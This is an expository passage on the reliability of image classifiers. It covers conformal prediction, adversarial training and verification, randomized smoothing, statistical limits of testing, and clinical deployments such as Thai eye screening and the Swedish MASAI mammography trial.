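A system can return a set of labels that is likely to include the correct one, instead of a single label with a score. Conformal prediction guarantees how often the set will include the correct label (its coverage), however poor the network is. For 90% coverage, the simplest version works as follows.

The developer takes 99 labelled cases that the network did not train on and computes a misfit score for each, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label. The developer sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold *q*. For a new case, the system returns the set of labels for which 1 minus the network's confidence is at most *q*. If *q* is 0.85, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. A picture with confidences of 0.60 for "dog", 0.30 for "wolf" and 0.10 for "fox" gets the set {dog, wolf}.

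If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its misfit score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and the set then contains the correct label. In general, with *n* labelled cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and if no scores are tied,

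$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where *C*(*x*) is the set of labels. A poor network still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets will be large.

The 90% is an average over all cases. The sets could contain the correct label for every patient in a group that makes up 90% of the total and for nobody in the remaining 10%. A guarantee for each individual input would be much more useful, but without assumptions about the data, a method can provide one only if its sets are nearly useless. Every X-ray is different, so without such assumptions the labelled cases provide almost no information about the correct label for one exact image. To guarantee 90% coverage for that image, a method must include each possible label in its set with a probability of at least 90%. With ten possible labels, the sets would contain at least nine on average.

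In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied a weaker guarantee, one that covers every group above a certain size. A crude way to get it is to raise overall coverage. If every group makes up at least a share δ of cases, and the sets miss the correct answer in at most a share αδ of all cases, no group can have a miss rate above α. To guarantee 90% coverage this way in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, overall coverage would have to be 99.5%, which can require much larger sets. Barber and colleagues proved that, for predictions of numerical values, no method can do much better if any collection of inputs counts as a group. Better guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups chosen in advance.

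### Coverage for each class

The labels are one such list. A developer can set a separate threshold for each class, using only the labelled cases in that class. This guarantees the chosen coverage in every class as long as new cases in each class resemble the labelled ones.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. The target was 90%. Each cell shows the result with one shared threshold, then with separate thresholds, all set on the original data.

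| Shift | Average coverage | Worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs (65 classes) | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs (345 classes) | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Clean to corrupted CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Human actions, different sensor (5 classes) | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

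With one shared threshold, the sets for photographs contained the correct label 98.1% of the time, well above the target, but the sets for one class contained it only 19.2% of the time. Separate thresholds mostly solved this problem but helped almost not at all when the sensor changed.

Han and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the shift, labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new data aren't enough to determine the right thresholds. As with estimates of accuracy, different relations between inputs and labels can produce the same unlabelled data. A method that guarantees coverage in all these cases must return unnecessarily large sets in some of them. But if only the frequency of each class has changed, separate thresholds for each class, set using the old data, still work.

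Labels from the new setting solve the problem, at a price. For *K* classes, setting every threshold to within a tolerance ε takes a number of labels proportional to

$$\frac{K \log K}{\varepsilon^2},$$

so halving the tolerance requires four times as many. In an experiment with 60 kinds of human action, the method needed at least 74 labelled examples of each, or 4,440 in total, before it could guarantee 90% coverage for all classes at once with 95% confidence. With fewer examples of a class, it has to include that class in every set. A class that makes up one case in 1,000 would yield 74 examples only after someone had labelled about 74,000 randomly chosen cases.

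## Can training or proof guarantee how a network will behave?

Developers can train a network to keep the same answer when an input changes slightly. This makes flipped answers much rarer but doesn't rule them out. Developers can also try to prove that the answer won't flip, but such a proof holds only for particular inputs and small changes.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered copy of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two parts:

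$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where *L* is the loss and *S* contains every change within the perturbation budget. The formula resembles the one for group DRO, with the worst near-copy of each image in place of the worst group.

Each training update handles the inner maximum by running PGD, the gradient attack with many small steps, on a batch of images. It then handles the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

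If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on it. But PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were always very similar. This suggests that PGD usually gets close to the worst change that gradient methods can find. As they acknowledge, the result doesn't rule out an isolated change that is much worse.

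Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89% accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. Networks also had to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images.

### A standard set of attacks

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, because some defences block an attack without removing the errors it is designed to find. For example, if a network rounds its inputs coarsely, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use the gradient to find adversarial examples, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack that doesn't need gradients may find them.

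*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews how often such defences have seemed stronger than they were. Researchers broke seven defences from one 2018 conference by working around useless gradients. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each defence, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The public leaderboard RobustBench now scores defences with AutoAttack, which makes the results comparable.

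A network's score under AutoAttack is still only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. According to Talluri, a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The score also covers only one kind of change to the input. When researchers tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and counted the worst result, accuracy was below random guessing.

### What robustness costs

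*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages. In the second row, the budget limits the total length of the change instead of the change to each colour value.

| Images and budget | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary network, unaltered images |
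|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for all 30. For more than half of the other networks, he had to use a related design.

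The best networks do better than the averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.3% accurate under attack. For ImageNet, the figures are 78.8% and 62.1%. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, and a robust one matches the ImageNet averages. Then the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of the images come from an attacker. That could be true of a malware detector, but it seems unlikely for a hospital scanner.

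### Where robust networks and people disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks that resist tiny changes to an image also draw the line between categories roughly where people do. The study used four highly robust ImageNet networks. A search program took two networks at a time and found pictures that they labelled differently, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An image generator produced the pictures, so they contained object-like shapes instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

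On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The majority answer of the other nine people matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better than chance even when all ten people agreed.

The result is partly due to how the researchers chose the pictures, which were meant to cause disagreement. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. But one network could have scored far above the rest. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's categories, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of them. In the actual experiment, no network stood out in this way.

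Networks that the search did not target give a better estimate of how much robust networks and people differ on strange pictures. On pictures designed to divide other networks, the same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near real photographs, and these pictures were not close to any.

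### Proving that an answer can't change

Attacks can show that a network makes an error near an image, but failed attacks can't show that it makes none. A verifier is a program that tries to settle the matter by proof. The usual property to prove is that the correct label keeps the highest score for every altered image within the budget. If $z_k$ is the network's score for label *k*, and the correct label of image *x* is *y*, the property is

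$$z_y(x') - z_k(x') > 0 \quad \text{for all } k \ne y \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

A verifier can't try every altered image, so it calculates with ranges of values. Take a tiny network whose input is one pixel *x* and which has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network answers "cat" if *s* is positive. At *x* = 0.5, the neurons give 0.8 and 0, so *s* is 0.5 and the answer is "cat". We want to prove that the answer stays the same if the pixel changes by up to 0.1.

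The pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4. These ranges give a lower bound on *s* of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, which doesn't rule out a negative *s*. The bound is lower than necessary because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs at *x* = 0.4, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at *x* = 0.6. The verifier can get better bounds by splitting the range at 0.5, where the second neuron switches on.

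| Range of *x* | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Lower bound on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 |

The lower bound on *s* is positive in both halves, so the answer is "cat" over the whole range. With a budget of 0.3, the property would be false, since *x* = 0.8 gives *s* = −0.1.

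In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits any range they don't settle, and repeats until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. The best verifiers use sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. In the example, $h_2$ is never above 2*x* − 0.8 between 0.4 and 0.6, so *s* is at least (2*x* − 0.2) − (2*x* − 0.8) − 0.3 = 0.3, and no split is needed.

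### Why verification is hard

Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of pieces, so 300 such neurons could produce $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Good bounds eliminate most of these pieces in practice. But Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem.

Proving how a network will behave can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 0 when the condition "*a* or not-*b* or *c*" holds and 1 when it doesn't. With one such neuron for each condition, and a few more to reject inputs between 0 and 1, the network can signal when every condition holds. Proving that it never gives this signal is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

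Such puzzles appear in an annual contest for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four of the 13 programs solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out solving many particular problems quickly.

### How far verifiers have come

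A well-known test in the contest uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Checking some of the 186 properties originally took days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. Proving stability for a large share of a test set usually requires a network trained to be easy to verify. The table shows three such networks from the contest. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label for every change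 within the budget.

| Images and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided, so the CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Bunzel's most robust network scored 75.3% at 8/255, but that is an upper limit because a better attack could lower it. A developer therefore has to choose between a network that probably resists attack on about three quarters of the images and one that has been proven to resist it on about a third.

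Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and the fourth-placed program did it 94 times. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may miss a false proof unless another program finds a counterexample. The tenth-placed program reported proofs for all 200 properties of some small transformer networks, while the winner proved 123. Nobody found an error in the 200 proofs, but the test's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the test may not expose false proofs.

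Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, so for an input very close to the boundary between two labels, the deployed network may give a different label from the one the verifier proved. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proof by adding noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the inside of the network, so their method works for networks of any size. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label:

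$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here *f* is the original network, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If we know only that $p_B$ is at most 1 − $p_A$, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe within a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe within 1.16.

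The proof relies on overlap. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so most of the votes must stay the same. The worst case is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The winning label's share of the votes then falls from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

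which is still above one half if δ is shorter than *R*. This doesn't conflict with the finding that random noise is a poor test for adversarial examples. The guarantee applies to the vote, and the original network can still be fragile at the unaltered image.

Cohen and colleagues used the method to get the first substantial guarantees for full-size ImageNet photographs.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
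|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. But a change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, shifts each value by only a third of one colour level. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget for attacks, corresponds to a radius of about 6.1.

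Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the system estimates them from samples, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Large radii require many samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the system can guarantee a radius of only about 2.5σ at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

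The network also has to classify noisy pictures well, which usually requires training it on noise and can lower its accuracy on clean images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training and most of the sampling by treating the network as approximately linear around each image. This is up to 494 times as fast on small devices, but the resulting radius is reliable only if the approximation is accurate.

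Another approach builds the guarantee into the network's design. If a change of length 1 in the input can move a two-label network's output by at most *K*, then an output of size |*f*(*x*)| can't change sign within a radius of |*f*(*x*)|/*K*. In an ordinary network, the easily computed limit on *K* is far too high to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a distance, *K* could be as high as 1,024. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use layers that can never increase distances, which keeps *K* at 1. They trained such networks with one to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 was up to 8 points higher than for earlier ones. These certificates need no sampling, so they have no sampling error.

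### What the proof leaves out

All of these methods prove that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A program that labels every X-ray healthy is stable under any budget. A network that relies on the background could give a provably stable wrong answer for a waterbird on land, because changing each colour value by 2/255 leaves the forest in place. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but computing it requires test images with known labels. For a new patient's X-ray, a verifier may be able to show that small changes wouldn't alter the diagnosis, but it can't show that the diagnosis is correct.

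Certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, applies to new images only if they come from the same source as the test images. A hospital could verify each new image as it arrives, if it has enough computing time, but it can't know in advance how many will pass.

The budget also only roughly captures what looks the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures of similarity to future research. Some tests in the verification contest are designed to capture this better. One checks whether a network still recognises an object when a camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. A proof then covers whatever digits that network can generate, which may differ from those people write.

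A third test represents several rewordings of a sentence as lists of numbers, draws the smallest box that contains them all, and checks whether every point in the box gets the same label. The winning program proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a natural rewording may lie outside the box.

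Proof is more useful for the collision-avoidance networks because their inputs are five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can write a rule for a whole range of distances and speeds, and a verifier can check every situation in that range. Nobody has a similar description of every X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. If developers had a formula that identified exactly those images, it would be a perfect classifier and they wouldn't need to train a network.

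## How much confidence in deployment does the evidence justify?

Nobody can write down every input that a proof about X-rays would have to cover, so the case for using an image classifier rests mainly on tests. Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. Suppose each case has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

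$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the tester needs about three million cases without an error, or 4.7 million if one error turns up.

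Good networks will often fail a test that requires three million cases without an error. A network with an error rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 28 million.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

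$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so 10,000 tests without a failure give roughly even odds that the next 10,000 cases will also have none. A tester can be more confident if there are good reasons, independent of the tests, to expect a low failure rate.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in systems whose failure could bring down an aircraft. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this target. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that would take about 340 years.

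Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish such low rates. They found that extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs would also require too much testing. They also considered running several separately written programs and using the majority's output. This turns several small failure rates into a tiny one only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as before. We have little reason to assume that neural networks fail independently. All 100 of the BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues trained failed on passive sentences, so using the majority's output would have failed too.

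In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly found that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although its writers concede elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

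Driving requires less extreme reliability, but demonstrating it still takes many miles. In the United States, about 1.09 people die in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. This is the rule of three again: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. With human drivers, about three people would die over that distance.

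RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to show a death rate as low as that of human drivers. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in less than two months, but the public would be sharing the road with all of them before anyone had established that they were safe. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so four million miles without one would be enough to show an equally low injury rate. That wouldn't show that the death rate was also low, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

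### What real use does to the calculation

The rule of three assumes that test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases in use. But failures often come in clusters. A badly adjusted scanner can spoil every image it takes for a month, and a thousand images handled correctly from a well-adjusted scanner are little evidence that this won't happen. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of face-matching software, repeated photographs of the same people made the standard error about twice what independent searches would have given, equivalent to having a quarter as many searches. If the same were true of three million cases without a failure, they would support a failure rate of at most one in 250,000 instead of one in a million.

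Testers also need to notice failures when they happen. A fatal crash is hard to miss, but a cancer that a network overlooks may not be discovered for two years, and until then the case looks like a success.

Test results also fully apply only while the system stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the figures were almost the same (45.0% and 44.5%). The update seems to be an improvement, but a clinic that gives extra attention to scores of 10 would give it to different women after the update, so earlier results would no longer fully apply.

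### Eye screening in Thailand

A network can remain accurate and still cause problems when its inputs change. Google developed a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there took the photographs and sent them away, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result. The network could in principle provide a result in ten minutes.

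*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test of a neural network on 25,326 eye photographs from the Thai screening programme, all clear enough for a diagnosis. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then studied the network in 11 Thai clinics, where lighting varied and nurses had little time for each patient (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The developers had set the network to reject unclear photographs, and it rejected more than a fifth of those taken in the clinics, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

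The network abstained when it couldn't give a reliable answer about a patient's photograph, which is usually sensible. But the clinics then told these patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought the photograph showed no disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If a fifth of them needed a specialist because of a rejected photograph, each of the 200 specialists would receive about 2,700 extra patients a year. The figure is rough because the rejection rate was for photographs rather than patients, but it shows how a network that rejects many photographs can overload the specialists it depends on. During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed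 rejected photographs together with the patient's records, which spared some patients the journey (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of the network in the Thai programme, found that it did at least as well as retina specialists, with a sensitivity of 91.4% to their 84.8% and nearly identical specificity. So the laboratory results were a fair guide to how well the network could read a clear photograph, but they didn't cover how many photographs would be clear or what would happen to the rest.

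### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a whole screening procedure, including the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

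The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical AI.

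| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the usual one. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure narrowly passed. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

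Getting this result did not require knowing which mammograms the software would misread. Random assignment made the two groups similar in everything except the reading procedure. The women's outcomes included the effects of unclear images, hidden slices, overconfident scores and radiologists who trusted the software too much or too little. If these problems had outweighed the benefits across the whole group, the trial would probably have shown it.

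The trial is less informative about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the women would have about 1,060 members in each arm and, with standard reading, about two interval cancers. If the software doubled that number, nobody could distinguish the two extra cancers from chance. The gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and breast densities, but those are large groups that the researchers had recorded.

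It is also unclear how much the women benefited. The new procedure found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore wouldn't have shown up before the next screening. Finding them earlier may have made them easier to treat, but some may never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks a real benefit is more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found harmless tumours.

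### Judging a classifier like a drug

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. On one view, hospitals can likewise use a classifier without being able to predict its individual errors, as long as a randomised trial shows that patients do better and the hospitals keep watching for problems afterwards. The MASAI trial is good evidence for this view, since the software helped radiologists find more cancers even though nobody can predict which cancers it will miss.

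Unlike an aspirin tablet, which contains the same substance in every hospital, a classifier receives inputs that depend on the scanner, the staff and the patients, and its developer may replace it every year. Repeating the MASAI trial for each new version would be impractical, because enrolling the women took 20 months and interval cancers could then take up to two years to appear.

So the argument depends heavily on monitoring, which is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women a year, with the same rates as in MASAI. Doctors find cancer in about 80 of them, either at screening or before the next one. With a sensitivity of 80%, screening misses 16 of these cancers. If a new scanner lowers sensitivity to 70%, screening misses 24. The yearly number of missed cancers varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the increase would barely stand out.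 The programme would also have to wait up to two years to count the missed cancers. Bissoto and colleagues suggest monitoring with slice discovery, which could direct attention to particular groups, but small groups produce even fewer cases to count.

Hospitals may also not monitor a program at all. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Nobody had noticed because, as Sánchez points out, doctors see alerts for one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a program works across thousands. The same would apply to a neural network, although this program was a simpler statistical model.

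### Asking for an account of failures

Others hold that good average results aren't enough when mistakes can kill, and that developers should be able to explain when their system fails. This demand is most convincing where the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure. In the MASAI mammography trial, standard reading missed about a quarter of the cancers, so 106,000 women were enough to detect an improvement. But no trial could show that a flight controller fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers need other reasons to believe it, such as a proof or a simple design whose possible faults they can list.

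The demand is also justified for systems that people attack. An attacker chooses the inputs and can reuse any that succeed, so a low past failure rate offers little protection.

For medical images, the demand is hard to meet. Verifiers can prove only that small changes to an image won't alter the answer, and lists of known weaknesses are incomplete. Explanations of individual answers may even do harm. Sánchez warns that a persuasive one can increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

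Under a strict requirement, Swedish doctors would also have had to keep using a procedure that finds fewer cancers until someone could explain the software's errors. Nobody can fully explain a radiologist's errors either. It seems reasonable to require instead that developers search for groups of cases where the system fails, report the ones they find and test the system again when its setting changes. A buyer would then have learned, for example, that a network for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a chest drain, though these steps wouldn't give a full account of the system's failures.

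### Limits on use, and people as a check

A third approach is to assume that the network will sometimes fail and to add safeguards. The developer states where the network may be used, for example with certain cameras and a minimum image quality. A person checks the network's answers, and a fallback covers cases that the network can't handle. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often present such safeguards in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

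A limit on use works best for properties that a program can measure, such as sharpness or the type of scanner. It can't exclude a slice that nobody has identified. The Thai network had such a limit, but at first the fallback for a rejected photograph was to send the patient to another clinic. A good safety case would have estimated how many photographs the network would reject and whether specialists had time to see those patients.

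Human checkers are less reliable than they might seem. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system as they rated how suspicious mammograms looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
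|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. People may follow bad advice from any source. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

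People who check a network's output also tend to miss what the network misses. Ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If a network missed 10% of all cancers, the network and reader together would miss 2.9% of cancers at the first rate and 6.1% at the second. An estimate based on the readers' unaided performance would therefore predict only about half of the cancers missed. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

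Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably prevent a model's errors from affecting their reasoning. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received language-model suggestions with deliberately inserted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

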